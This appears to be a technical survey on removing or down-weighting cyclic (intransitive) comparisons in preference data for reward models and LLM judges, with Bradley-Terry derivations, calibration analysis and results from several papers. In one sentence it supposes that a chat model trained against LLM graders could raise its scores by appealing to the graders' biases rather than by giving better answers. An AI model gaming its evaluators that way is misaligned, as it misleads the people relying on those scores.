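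The residual can be nonzero even when there is no cycle. If A had beaten D, all six verdicts would fit the order A, B, C, D, but the consistent part would be 5 out of 6. The remaining 1 is residual because every win counts as a gap of 1, when A should be further ahead of D than of B. Using log odds as the target gaps avoids this problem. The residual is then zero exactly when the log odds sum to zero around every loop, which is Xing's condition for Bradley-Terry scores to reproduce the data. But log odds require several judgments per pair, because a single judgment makes them infinite.

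### Turning residuals into weights

Jiang and colleagues use the total residual as a "certificate of reliability" for a whole ranking. Cycle reweighting needs a further step, which is to convert residuals into weights on the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

One simple choice is w = 1/(1 + residual²), which would give "D beats A" a weight of 0.31, "A beats B" and "C beats D" 0.5, and the other three comparisons 0.8. A developer could instead flag only comparisons with a residual above a cutoff such as 1.2. In a plain cycle of three, the residuals are all 1, so every weight would fall to 0.5 and the developer wouldn't have to guess which verdict is wrong.

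Minimizing absolute errors instead of squared ones may flag outliers better, since extreme comparisons distort the fit less. In the example, every best fit under this variant gives "D beats A" a residual of at least 2, compared with 1.5 under least squares. But there are many best fits here, so the other residuals depend on which one the software returns.

None of the cleaning methods above uses weights like these in a training loss. Hu and colleagues use their weights only to choose which arrows to delete. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closer, but it relies on an existing reward model to identify suspect labels.

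Any such weighting assumes that a large residual indicates a bad comparison, but Jiang and colleagues say that cyclic inconsistencies may be inherent in the data.

### Are the deleted comparisons errors?

The main argument for deletion is that wrong comparisons lie in more cycles than correct ones. Suppose the responses have a true order and each verdict is right with probability p, independently of the others. Take two responses that are d places apart in that order. A wrong verdict between them forms a cycle with a response ranked in between if the other two verdicts are both right, which has probability p². A correct verdict forms one only if the other two are both wrong, which has probability (1−p)². Responses ranked above or below both of them contribute p(1−p) in either case. With d−1 responses in between, a wrong verdict therefore lies in

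$$(d-1)\bigl(p^2 - (1-p)^2\bigr) = (d-1)(2p-1)$$

more cycles of three, on average, than a correct one.

With ten responses and 90% of verdicts right, a wrong verdict between the best and worst responses lies in about 6.5 cycles of three on average, and a correct one in 0.08. Between neighbors in the ranking (d = 1), a verdict lies in 0.72 cycles on average, whether it is right or wrong. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu et al.) gives an approximate version of this argument for errors that span most of the ranking. It also states that its inequality holds at any distance, but the inequality fails for neighbors.

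Liu and colleagues tested the greedy method on simulated graphs of 8 to 12 responses in which 70% to 90% of comparisons were correct. Across 25 settings with 1,000 trials each, 85.2% of the comparisons it removed were errors, whereas 20.1% would have been errors if comparisons had been removed at random. The greedy method's share rose from 76.3% with 8 responses to 91.6% with 12. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Liu and colleagues give this share as 50–70% without explaining the difference.

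The simulation assumes that a true ranking exists and that every pair has the same error rate. Real judges probably err most on close pairs, where cycles are least informative, so detection rates are probably lower in practice than in the simulation.

Small sets are harder still. Suppose four responses have a true order and the judge gets exactly one of the six verdicts wrong, with every pair equally likely. Half the time the error is between neighbors and no cycle appears. Working through the other cases gives these results:

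| Method | Share of errors it deletes | Share of its deletions that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy deletion, random tie-breaks | 22% | 38% |
| Exact smallest deletion | 28% | 56% |
| Win-count rule | 50% | 33% |

The win-count rule catches every error that creates a cycle, but it deletes two correct comparisons for each wrong one. If 85% of the flagged comparisons were errors, reversing them instead of deleting them would produce labels about as accurate as the rest of the data, but if only 56% were errors, the reversed labels would be barely better than coin flips.

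Pooling judges helps only with errors they don't share. Hu and colleagues' theorem on recovering the true order assumes that each judge reverses fewer than half of the true arrows, which is a mild condition, but it also assumes that the judges err independently. If they all favor longer answers, pooling preserves that bias.

### Cost and ties

The graph algorithms take almost no time to run, and most of the time goes to collecting comparisons. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues report that the greedy step takes under a millisecond for up to eight responses, compared with 1 to 10 seconds for the judge's verdicts. Eight responses need 28 comparisons. Judging each pair in both orders doubles that to 56, and using three judges triples it to 168. A filter can't detect cycles whose comparisons are missing, but REPAIR and HodgeRank can still produce a ranking from sparse data.

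The methods also differ in how they treat a judge's ties. Zhang and colleagues don't allow for them, Liu and colleagues drop them, and *ELSPR* turns them into two-way arrows. The judge in the earlier example preferred A to C both times but otherwise picked whichever response came first, so B ties with both A and C. If a two-way arrow counts as a win for each side, A and B have two wins each and C has one. The *ELSPR* rule then keeps both verdicts for A over C and the one verdict for B over C in which B came first, and discards the other three. The label for B over C is correct in this case, but the judge chose B only because it came first.

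## What does removing a cycle do to the scores and confidence of a fitted model?

Deleting the comparisons behind a cycle usually pushes a Bradley-Terry model's scores further apart, so its predictions become more confident. Whether they also become more accurate depends largely on whether the deleted comparisons were flukes. Most of the calculations below use the simplest scalar model, which has a separate score parameter for each response. Neural reward models share parameters across responses, so the results apply to them only in part.

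### Why a cycle pulls scores together

Fitting adjusts each score until no small change would lower the loss. Take a comparison between responses i and j in which the model gives i a chance $p_{ij}$ of winning. If i won, raising its score lowers the loss at a rate of $1 - p_{ij}$. If i lost, raising its score increases the loss at a rate of $p_{ij}$. At the best fit these effects cancel across all of i's comparisons, which rearranges to

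$$\text{observed wins of } i = \sum_{\text{comparisons of } i} p_{ij}$$

The right-hand side is the number of wins the model expects, so the best-fitting scores make each response's expected wins equal its observed wins. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit this result to a 1979 paper by Fienberg. Many sets of probabilities would reproduce the same win totals. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the highest entropy of these sets, meaning that they add as little information as possible beyond the totals.

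A cycle adds one win and one loss for each response in it. Each response's wins minus losses stay the same but are spread over more comparisons, so the fitted scores move closer together. If the only data are that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three scores are equal and every prediction is 50%.

### An example with thirty judgments

Ten annotators judge each pair among three responses, A, B and C. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 7 times, and C beats A 6 times. A therefore has 11 wins (7 against B and 4 against C), B has 10 and C has 9.

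B won exactly half its comparisons, so its score must lie midway between the other two. Call the gap between neighbors g. Matching A's wins requires

$$10\,\sigma(g) + 10\,\sigma(2g) = 11$$

which gives g ≈ 0.134. The model predicts that A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 53% and A beats C 57%. A's expected wins are then 5.33 + 5.67, or 11, as they should be.

In every ten comparisons, each response wins 1.67 more than the model predicts against the response it beats in the cycle, and 1.67 fewer against the one it loses to. Each response's surplus against one opponent has to cancel its deficit against the other, so the errors must be equal in size and form a cycle.

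The fit also contains very little information about how strong the cycle was. Hamilton and colleagues point out that reversing one win on each side of a triangle leaves all the win totals unchanged. For example, with 10 comparisons per pair, if A beat B 10 times, B beat C 10 times and C beat A 9 times, the totals would be 11, 10 and 9. The totals, and therefore the scores, would be the same if A and B split their comparisons evenly, B and C did too, and A beat C 6 times, but there would be no cycle.

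Deleting the ten judgments of A against C lets the model match the other two pairs exactly, with 70% for A over B and 70% for B over C. The score gap in each pair grows from 0.134 to 0.847. The gap between A and C is the sum of the two, 1.69, so the model gives A an 84% chance of beating C, although A won only 40% of the deleted judgments.

Filtering raises the average log loss on all 30 judgments from 0.69 to 0.80. Guessing 50% every time would score about 0.69, so the filtered model is worse than guessing. But on the 20 judgments that were kept, its loss falls from 0.67 to 0.61, so a researcher who tested only on those would report an improvement.

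Expected calibration error is less reliable here. With bins 10 percentage points wide, it rises from 0.06 for the full model to 0.15 for the filtered model, in agreement with the log loss. This is partly because all three of the full model's predictions fall in one bin, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel. When each pair is measured separately, the average gap between prediction and frequency falls slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, because the filtered model is exactly right on two pairs, though badly wrong on the third.

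### Reducing the weight instead

Suppose the developer keeps the A–C judgments but gives them a weight w between 0 and 1. B's score stays midway between the others, and the condition on A's wins becomes

$$\sigma(g) + w\,\sigma(2g) = 0.7 + 0.4w$$

Fractional weights cause no difficulty. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, notes that the standard fitting algorithm, which dates back to 1929, can handle them. Solving for several values of w gives:

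| Weight on A–C | A over B, and B over C | A over C | Average log loss, all 30 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 57% | 0.689 |
| 0.75 | 55% | 60% | 0.690 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 65% | 0.696 |
| 0.25 | 62% | 72% | 0.718 |
| 0 | 70% | 84% | 0.802 |

Most of the increase in log loss comes from removing the last quarter of the weight. Halving the weight raises log loss by only 0.007, whereas going from a quarter to zero raises it by 0.084. If the cycle is real, moderate down-weighting is therefore a much smaller mistake than deletion.

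Raising the weight above 1 moves the scores the other way. At a weight of 2 all three are equal, and above 2 the order reverses, with C first and A last. The same would happen if annotators had judged A against C more than 20 times with the same 60% result. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, that when no scores fit the data, Bradley-Terry training finds the closest probabilities that scores can produce. It measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. So even without filtering, the fitted scores depend on which pairs annotators compared most.

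### When deletion helps, and when it overshoots

The filtered model would be better if A really beats C 84% of the time and the ten judgments were a fluke. Its expected log loss on new judgments drawn evenly from the three pairs would then be 0.55, compared with 0.65 for the full model. If the other two rates stay at 70%, filtering lowers the expected loss whenever the true rate for A over C is above about 64%.

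A fluke of that size is unlikely after ten independent judgments. If A's true win rate against C were 84%, A would win four or fewer of the ten only about once in 600 tries. With a single judgment, C would win 16% of the time, so a fluke is plausible. The case for deletion is strongest when each pair has been judged once, and it weakens as judgments accumulate.

Alternatively, the three responses may be almost equally good, with no real cycle. A likelihood-ratio test of the full Bradley-Terry fit gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the thirty judgments don't firmly rule this out. Deletion would make the model overconfident in this case too.

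Applying the same rule to a whole dataset creates a further problem. Suppose there are many prompts, each with three responses whose true pairwise preference rates are 70%, 70% and 84%, and one judgment per pair. The Bradley-Terry model is exactly right for this data and no annotator has circular preferences, but about 15% of the prompts will still contain a cycle by chance. As Hamilton and colleagues explain, the model makes the two directions around a triangle equally likely, so half of these cycles run each way.

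If the filter deletes all three comparisons in each cycle, as the win-count rule does, A beats B in 74% of the remaining judgments and A beats C in 91%. Deleting one comparison at random from each cycle gives 71% and 86%. Upsets, in which the weaker response wins, are more likely than other results to be part of a cycle, so the filter removes too many of them. A model fitted to the remaining judgments will be overconfident even though every cycle arose by chance.

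Deleting noise may not improve calibration, because a calibrated model has to match how often people choose each response, including the weaker one. Filtering can still help if the training labels contain mistakes that the test labels don't, for example because more careful annotators produced the test set.

### When no finite scores fit

Deletion has a more extreme effect when each pair has only one judgment. The cycle A beats B, B beats C, C beats A gives all three equal scores. After "C beats A" is deleted, widening the gaps between the scores always lowers the loss, so no finite scores fit best. The predicted probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C move from 50% toward 100% for as long as fitting continues.

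Ford showed in 1957 that finite best-fitting scores exist exactly when, however the responses are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Hunter restates this condition using a graph with an arrow from i to j if response i beat response j at least once. The graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a path along the arrows leads from every response to every other.

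Unlike the preference graphs in earlier sections, this graph can have arrows in both directions between two responses. The thirty-judgment example therefore still has finite scores after deletion, because B beat A three times and C beat B three times, which leaves a path from C back to A. A graph with no loops never meets Ford's condition, because at least one response in it has no losses. Hunter had the same problem with results from the 2002 NASCAR season. Four of the 87 drivers had finished last in every race they entered, and Hunter had to remove them before fitting a version of the model for races.

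Butler and Whelan show that when the condition fails, the fitted probability that i beats j is 100% if a path leads from i to j but not back. If there is no path in either direction, the data don't determine the probability.

Both cases occur in the four-response example from the previous section. When trained on all six verdicts, the model scores A and B 1.10 higher than C and D. It gives A a 75% chance of beating D, although D won their only comparison. Deleting "D beats A" sends every prediction to 100%, including the one for A over D. The win-count rule keeps only "A beats C", "B beats C" and "B beats D", so those three predictions go to 100%, but the prediction for A against D could be anything from 0% to 100%.

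Statisticians have ways to keep the scores finite. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) transforms the win counts so that the graph is always strongly connected. Another option is to penalize large gaps between scores, but then the penalty largely determines the model's confidence. If the only data is one comparison that A won, a penalty of 0.05 times the squared gap gives A an 84% chance of winning, and reducing the multiplier to 0.005 raises that to 97%.

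### Projection compared with deletion

Jiang and colleagues prove that the residual in HodgeRank, their least-squares method, is "divergence-free", meaning its inflow and outflow balance at every response. Subtracting it from the data therefore does not change the least-squares scores.

The thirty judgments show how this differs from deletion. In log odds, A leads B by 0.85, B leads C by 0.85, and C leads A by 0.41. The least-squares scores put A 0.15 above B and B 0.15 above C. The remainder is a flow of 0.70 around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. After subtracting this flow, A leads B by 0.15, B leads C by 0.15, and A leads C by 0.29. These leads contain no cycle and give the same scores.

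Deleting the A–C pair leaves 0.70 of cyclic flow in each of the other two pairs. Without the third comparison to cancel it, the model fits that flow as a real difference in quality, and the score gaps between neighbors become nearly six times as wide.

Least squares on log odds is not quite the same as a Bradley-Terry fit. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) warn in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that a Bradley-Terry fit to win-loss data need not recover the Hodge score component. The two fits are close in the example, with gaps of 0.134 and 0.147. But if A had beaten B 9 times, B had beaten C 9 times and C had beaten A 8 times, the win totals and the Bradley-Terry gap would be unchanged, while the least-squares gap would be 0.27.

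Projection can therefore measure a cycle or produce scores that ignore it, but it does not make a model more decisive. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses the same kind of projection to rank language models because this projection gives well-defined scores even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

### How far this carries to neural reward models

The theory fits a leaderboard better than it fits a reward model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that Chatbot Arena had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 comparisons per model, while reward-model data typically include each response in only one comparison. If every response had its own score, nearly every prompt would violate Ford's condition before any filtering, and training would widen the score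 gap between every two compared responses without limit.

Neural reward models avoid this because they compute all scores from shared parameters. The last layer is usually a weighted sum of features the network extracts from the text. Repeating the earlier derivation for one of these weights gives a similar balance for features instead of responses. At the best fit, the total difference in each feature between winners and losers equals the total expected under the model's predicted probabilities.

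For example, if a model's only feature is which response is longer, and the longer response won 60 of 100 training comparisons, the model gives the longer response a 60% chance of winning. If a filter deletes 15 of the 40 comparisons that the shorter response won, the prediction rises to 60/85, or 71%. It rises for every prompt, including those with a single pair, which can't contain a cycle for the filter to remove. If the filter had deleted the same share of wins for longer and shorter responses, the prediction would have stayed at 60%. Filtering a few prompts can therefore change a neural model's confidence on all prompts, but the size of the change depends on what the deleted comparisons have in common.

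Scores stay finite partly because similar responses win on some prompts and lose on others, so the shared weights can't fit all the labels unless the network is large enough to memorize them. Developers also tend to stop after one or a few passes through the data, and they often use regularization, which penalizes large weights. These choices limit overconfidence after filtering too, so the jump from 50% to 100% is a limiting case that shouldn't be expected in real reward models.

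Pukdee and colleagues provide some evidence that neural networks behave as the theory predicts when scores cannot fit the data. They trained small two-layer networks on artificial comparisons among 16 items. One set of preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, and another did not but had the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the networks learned nearly the same scores from both sets. The average error in their predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry preferences and 6.6 for the others, so a large dataset did not remove the mismatch. The study did not test cycle filtering.

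Deletion also discards information. In the thirty-judgment example, it leaves A and C linked only through B, and the standard error of the gap between them rises from 0.52 to 0.98. Pukdee and colleagues define a general measure of such links, called connectivity, that also works for neural networks, where one comparison can provide information about another through shared features. They trained linear reward models on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts. Training on HH-RLHF, a dataset with low connectivity to those prompts, gave 74.0% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for SHP, whose connectivity was almost five times as high. The datasets differ in other ways, so this result only suggests that higher connectivity improves accuracy.

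Overconfidence doesn't matter for some uses, such as picking the best of several responses. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of its scores selects the same best response. In reinforcement learning, however, wider gaps between scores can act as a stronger incentive unless the developer rescales the rewards.

### What temperature scaling can repair

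Temperature scaling is a cheap correction for overconfidence after training. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes it for process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a solution. The developer divides the model's raw outputs by a single number T, chosen to give the best-calibrated probabilities on held-out data. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, the prediction becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{T}\right)$$

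A value of T above 1 moves every prediction toward 50%.

In the thirty-judgment example, temperature scaling fully reverses the effect of deletion on the predictions. The filtered model's score gaps are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.69. Dividing them by T ≈ 6.3, the value that minimizes log loss on all 30 judgments, returns the predictions to 53%, 53% and 57%, the same as without filtering. The correction is complete only because deletion stretched all the gaps by the same factor. It also requires contested comparisons in the held-out data. If the developer filtered the held-out set in the same way, the best T would be 1 and the model would stay overconfident.

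Temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong ranking. If the filter had deleted the A–B pair instead, the model would rank B first, C second and A last, and would give B a 78% chance of beating A, although B won only 30% of their judgments. No positive T can move that prediction below 50%. The log loss on all 30 judgments keeps falling as T increases, so the best temperature scaling can do is push every prediction toward 50%. The same limit applies when the model chooses among several responses, the task *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) uses to assess calibration on RewardBench 2, because changing the temperature never changes which response the model ranks first.

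A single temperature also can't distinguish contested pairs from clear ones when the model gives both the same score gap. Suppose a filtered model predicts 84% for two equally large groups of pairs, and people agree with it 84% of the time in one group and 40% in the other. The best temperature is about 3.4, which lowers both predictions to 62%. The expected calibration error is then zero, but the prediction is off by 22 percentage points in each group. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that *Know What You Don't Know* also describes, can fit any nondecreasing curve from scores to probabilities. When applied to score gaps, it has the same limitation because it must also give equal gaps equal probabilities.

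## What happened when models were trained on cleaned comparisons?

Generative judges trained on cleaned comparisons became much more consistent, but they agreed with people about as often as before. Chat models trained with cleaned rewards scored slightly higher on benchmarks, often by little more than the variation between training runs. The experiments come from five projects, none of which trained a scalar reward model on cleaned comparisons. They therefore don't show how such a model would compare with one trained on the same amount of raw data.

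### A judge trained on filtered verdicts

*ELSPR* is the most direct test of filtering. It used responses from 21 language models to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions made up of five prompt sets. Qwen2.5-Max, a large model, compared responses from 14 of the models, and its verdicts became the training data. The other seven models supplied the responses for testing. For each prompt set, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, on all the verdicts, another on the roughly 80% that the filter kept, and a third on a random 80%.

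The table gives each judge's non-transitivity, the share of test responses that belong to a cyclic group. Lower figures mean more consistent verdicts. The test prompts are the same as in training, but the responses come from different models.

| Prompt set | All verdicts | Random 20% deleted | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful_Base | 62.0% | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| Vicuna | 57.5% | 63.6% | 43.9% |
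| Oasst | 55.8% | 58.8% | 47.0% |
| Koala | 64.3% | 60.4% | 48.5% |
| Self-Instruct | 59.7% | 57.1% | 49.0% |
| Average | 59.9% | 60.1% | 46.7% |

Random deletion made no difference on average, so the smaller dataset does not explain the improvement. *ELSPR* reports no error bars, but random deletion gives a rough idea of the noise. It moved non-transitivity by 1 to 6 points in either direction, whereas filtering lowered it by 9 to 17 points.

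The improvement carried over to new prompts. The researchers tested every judge on all five prompt sets, and average non-transitivity fell from 64.28% to 50.50%. On the four sets that a judge was not trained on, it fell from 65.4% to 51.5%, about as much as on the set it was trained on. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B in place of Qwen2.5-7B, the average fell from 60.6% to 48.1%. With each model, the judge trained on filtered data was more consistent in all 25 combinations of training set and test set.

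Filtering barely changed how often the judges agreed with people. On about 650 prompts, each with two responses and verdicts from four people, average agreement rose from 66.5% to 67.1%. The gains for the five pairs of judges ranged from 0 to 1.2 points. The average gain amounts to about four prompts, while the sampling error of a single judge's score is nearly 2 points. A small real gain is still plausible, because some of that error cancels when both judges in a pair are scored on the same prompts, and no judge trained on filtered data did worse than its partner. But *ELSPR* gives no human agreement figures for the randomly cut data or for the Llama judges, so this gain has neither a control for data size nor a replication.

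The judges trained on Qwen2.5-Max's filtered verdicts were much more consistent than Qwen2.5-Max itself, but less accurate. Their non-transitivity was 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for Qwen2.5-Max, and they agreed with people 67.1% of the time, compared with 68.9%.

Part of the consistency gain may come from reduced position bias. In the test, as in the filter, verdicts that change with presentation order become two-way arrows, which enlarge the cyclic groups. The filter never keeps both verdicts when they conflict, so a judge trained on the filtered data learns to give the same answer whichever response comes first. That alone would lower non-transitivity. Deleting only the verdicts that changed with presentation order would have shown how much of the gain comes from this, but the researchers did not try it.

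The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. In a repeat of the experiment with instructions that allowed ties, filtering lowered average non-transitivity only from 78.5% to 75.1%, about a quarter of the original improvement. On the Vicuna set, non-transitivity rose from 83.2% to 85.9%. *ELSPR* attributes the rise to ties, because a group in which every pair ties does not count as cyclic. The judge trained on all the verdicts declared ties on 10.1% of Vicuna comparisons, compared with 6.1% for the judge trained on filtered verdicts.

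### A judge trained on repaired rankings

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu and colleagues also compared accuracy using equal amounts of data. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on Summarize from Feedback with 10% of the labels flipped, and another on the pairs that REPAIR generated from those noisy labels. In the first experiment, REPAIR's output was about twice the size of the noisy dataset. In the second, they cut it to the same size. Each test used 200 held-out examples.

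| Experiment | Training data | Agreement with people | Sets of five without a cycle | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% |
| First | Noisy labels | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| First | REPAIR, double size | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% |
| Second | None | 62.9% | 84.7% | 68.2% |
| Second | Noisy labels | 71.3% | 92.4% | 79.6% |
| Second | REPAIR, equal size | 69.1% | 96.3% | 88.9% |

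Fine-tuning on the noisy labels produced most of the increase in cycle-free sets, and REPAIR added about four points. Agreement with people did not improve in either experiment. With equal amounts of data, agreement fell by 2.2 points, which Liu and colleagues attributed to information lost when they sampled REPAIR's output.

That fall is weak evidence of harm, because differences of two or three points are within the noise of these tests. The untrained model's agreement differs by 1.4 points between the two experiments, and its share of cycle-free sets by 3.6. When Liu and colleagues had REPAIR rank responses with the Bradley-Terry model instead of win-loss rates, agreement was 71.2%, almost the same as with noisy labels, and 98.6% of sets were cycle-free.

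Another result suggests that judges learn whatever form of consistency their training data has. Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge reverses its verdict when asked which response is worse instead of which is better. The judge trained on REPAIR's output reversed its verdict 60.8% of the time. After they added comparisons that asked for the worse response, this rose to 87.9%, while agreement with people fell from 70.1% to 69.7%. Likewise, a judge trained on labels without cycles learns to give verdicts with fewer cycles, whether or not those verdicts are right.

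More consistent verdicts can still be useful when they are hardly more accurate. Liu and colleagues repeated the first experiment on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries, with ten passages per query and a ranking by GPT-3.5-turbo as the reference. REPAIR raised the share of cycle-free sets from 86.7% to 91.3%, but agreement with the reference rose only from 74.7% to 75.0%. They then used each judge inside a sorting algorithm, which compares some of the pairs and infers the rest. The correlation between the sorted list and the reference ranking rose from 0.581 to 0.610. A sorting algorithm relies on transitivity, so a judge with fewer contradictions can produce a better list.

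A scalar reward model is always consistent, so it would gain nothing from this. Of the benefits measured in these judges, only better agreement with people could carry over to a scalar model, and the evidence for that benefit is the weakest.

### Why accuracy hardly moved

The small effect on accuracy is roughly what one should expect. Suppose a fraction q of annotators prefer response A to response B, and someone then flips a random fraction f of the labels. The share of labels that favor A becomes

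$$q' = (1-f)\,q + f\,(1-q) = f + (1-2f)\,q$$

If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a 70% preference becomes 66% and a 90% preference becomes 82%. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the preferred option stays above 50%, so a model with enough data will pick the same winner as it would without the noise, but with less confidence. Removing random errors should therefore change a model's probabilities much more than its choices. None of the five projects measured whether those probabilities were calibrated.

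Cycles also account for only a small part of the disagreement between judges and people. If five responses have a true order, six of their ten pairs are not neighbors in that order, and a single wrong verdict on any of those six creates a cycle. When errors are rare, the share of sets with a cycle is therefore about six times the random error rate. In the equal-size experiment, that share fell from 7.6% to 3.7%, which corresponds to random errors falling from about 1.3% to 0.6% of verdicts.

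If all of that improvement were real, accuracy would rise by less than one point. The judges disagreed with people on about 30% of pairs, and removing cycles cannot correct nearly all of this disagreement because it is compatible with a consistent order. The calculation assumes that every pair has the same error rate. If judges err more on close pairs, filtering would miss many of those errors too.

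### Chat models rewarded with filtered verdicts

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues trained chat models instead of judges. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), applies the greedy filter during reinforcement learning, then rewards each response by its wins minus its losses in the remaining comparisons. Qwen3-32B judged the comparisons. The main experiment trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user prompts with GRPO, an algorithm that makes a response more likely when its reward is above the average for responses to the same prompt.

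The table shows scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Each score is the mean over five training runs, shown with the standard deviation.

| Reward | Overall | Code | Math | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 47.0 ± 0.5 | 45.0 ± 0.8 | 55.3 ± 0.4 |
| Raw win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 49.0 ± 1.6 | 47.0 ± 1.5 | 58.8 ± 1.3 |
| Random deletion within cycles | 51.6 ± 0.9 | 49.8 ± 1.8 | 46.6 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 1.6 |
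| Random reversal within cycles | 51.0 ± 1.0 | 50.9 ± 1.4 | 45.1 ± 1.8 | 57.0 ± 1.2 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 51.6 ± 1.2 | 47.4 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 0.9 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 53.2 ± 1.4 | 47.2 ± 1.4 | 58.3 ± 1.0 |

TCR beat raw win rates by 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues report running t-tests but give no p-values. A t-test on the figures in the table gives a p-value of about 0.09 for TCR against raw win rates and about 0.6 for TCR against HodgeRank. This experiment alone doesn't establish that filtering helped, or that it worked any differently from HodgeRank's least-squares method.

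Further runs make a small advantage more believable. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four versions of the judge's instructions, and TCR beat raw win rates by 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.7 points. The average gap is 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.3 if each figure comes from five independent runs, as in the main experiment. One of the four versions appears to match the main experiment, yet both methods scored about a point lower with it than before, so the gap between the methods was more stable than their scores.

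Nearly all of the gain on Arena-Hard came from code. TCR raised the code score by 4.2 points over raw win rates, and by 2.1 points in a second experiment that trained Qwen3-8B with GSPO, a related algorithm. The changes in math and writing were between −1.0 and +0.6. Math did not improve, though one might expect filtering to help most in both math and code, where answers are clearly right or wrong and contradictory verdicts are therefore more likely to be mistakes.

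Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4.1 also graded, the first-turn score rose from 7.58 to 8.06 for the larger model and from 6.89 to 7.46 for the smaller one. Both gains are several times the standard deviation between runs. On WritingBench, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded, the score rose from 8.44 to 8.56 for the larger model and fell from 8.39 to 8.37 for the smaller one.

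All three benchmarks use language models as graders. If those graders share some of Qwen3-32B's biases, a chat model could score higher by appealing to those biases rather than by giving better answers.

A reward can be free of cycles and still be poor. Liu and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B score each response separately from 1 to 10, which makes cycles impossible. The larger model trained on those scores got 48.4 on Arena-Hard, slightly below its score before training.

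### Is cycle removal the reason for the gain?

The HodgeRank result raises doubts about this. With every pair compared, HodgeRank scores are proportional to wins minus losses. GRPO then rescales the rewards within each group to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so HodgeRank and raw win rates give the same rewards if the judge declares no ties. Yet the models trained with them scored 0.9 points apart on Arena-Hard, a difference more than two-thirds as large as the gain from TCR. This difference must come from ties, chance or some unreported difference between the runs.

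TCR's rewards also usually match raw win rates, because the filter deletes nothing when a group has no cycle. In Liu and colleagues' tests on RewardBench 2, with four responses per prompt and the main experiment's judge instructions, 6.7% of prompts had a cycle. At that rate, the filter would change the rewards for only about 67 of the 1,000 training prompts.

The true number may be higher, because larger groups contain more cycles and responses from a single chat model are probably closer in quality than those in a benchmark. Still, changes to so few prompts are unlikely to explain the whole gain. Another plausible explanation is how the two methods score ties. If the win-rate baseline gives neither response credit for a tie, a response that ties gets the same reward as one that loses, whereas TCR treats a tie as halfway between a win and a loss. A baseline that rewarded raw wins minus losses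 would remove this difference.

Random deletion serves as a control because it also breaks every cycle but selects the verdicts to delete by chance. It did no better than raw win rates, so making the verdicts consistent did not help on its own. If TCR's advantage comes from its filter, it must be because the filter selects better verdicts to delete.

The reversal control is less informative. Liu and colleagues interpret its low score as evidence that cycles come from random uncertainty rather than firmly held wrong judgments. But their procedure reverses a randomly chosen verdict in each cycle. If a cycle of three contains one mistake, it will reverse a correct verdict two-thirds of the time, so we would expect a poor result whatever caused the mistake. The score was also only 0.6 points below raw win rates, which is within the noise. A fairer test would reverse the same verdicts that TCR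 deletes.

Liu and colleagues also compared TCR with rewards from a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Qwen3-8B scored 50.0 ± 0.3 on Arena-Hard with those rewards and 52.5 ± 1.0 with TCR, which they take as support for extracting a consensus explicitly. However, it scored 51.9 ± 0.8 with raw win rates from the same 32-billion-parameter judge that TCR used, so the filter explains at most about 0.6 points of the 2.5-point difference. Most of the difference probably comes from getting the rewards from a much larger model.

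### Choosing responses and tuning data

In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu and colleagues tested cycle removal mostly without training a model. Their method, called PGED in the published version and GED in an earlier one, pools the judges' comparisons and removes cycles. In the main test, Qwen2-72B wrote ten responses to each question. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B compared the responses, and PGED picked the best.

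Picking a response at random gave an average score of 51.29 across five benchmarks. Pooling the judges without removing cycles raised this to 54.87, and removing cycles raised it to 56.05. When Hu and colleagues used four judges individually, removing cycles raised the average by 0.9 to 2.0 points. Scores rose on every benchmark with both individual and pooled judges.

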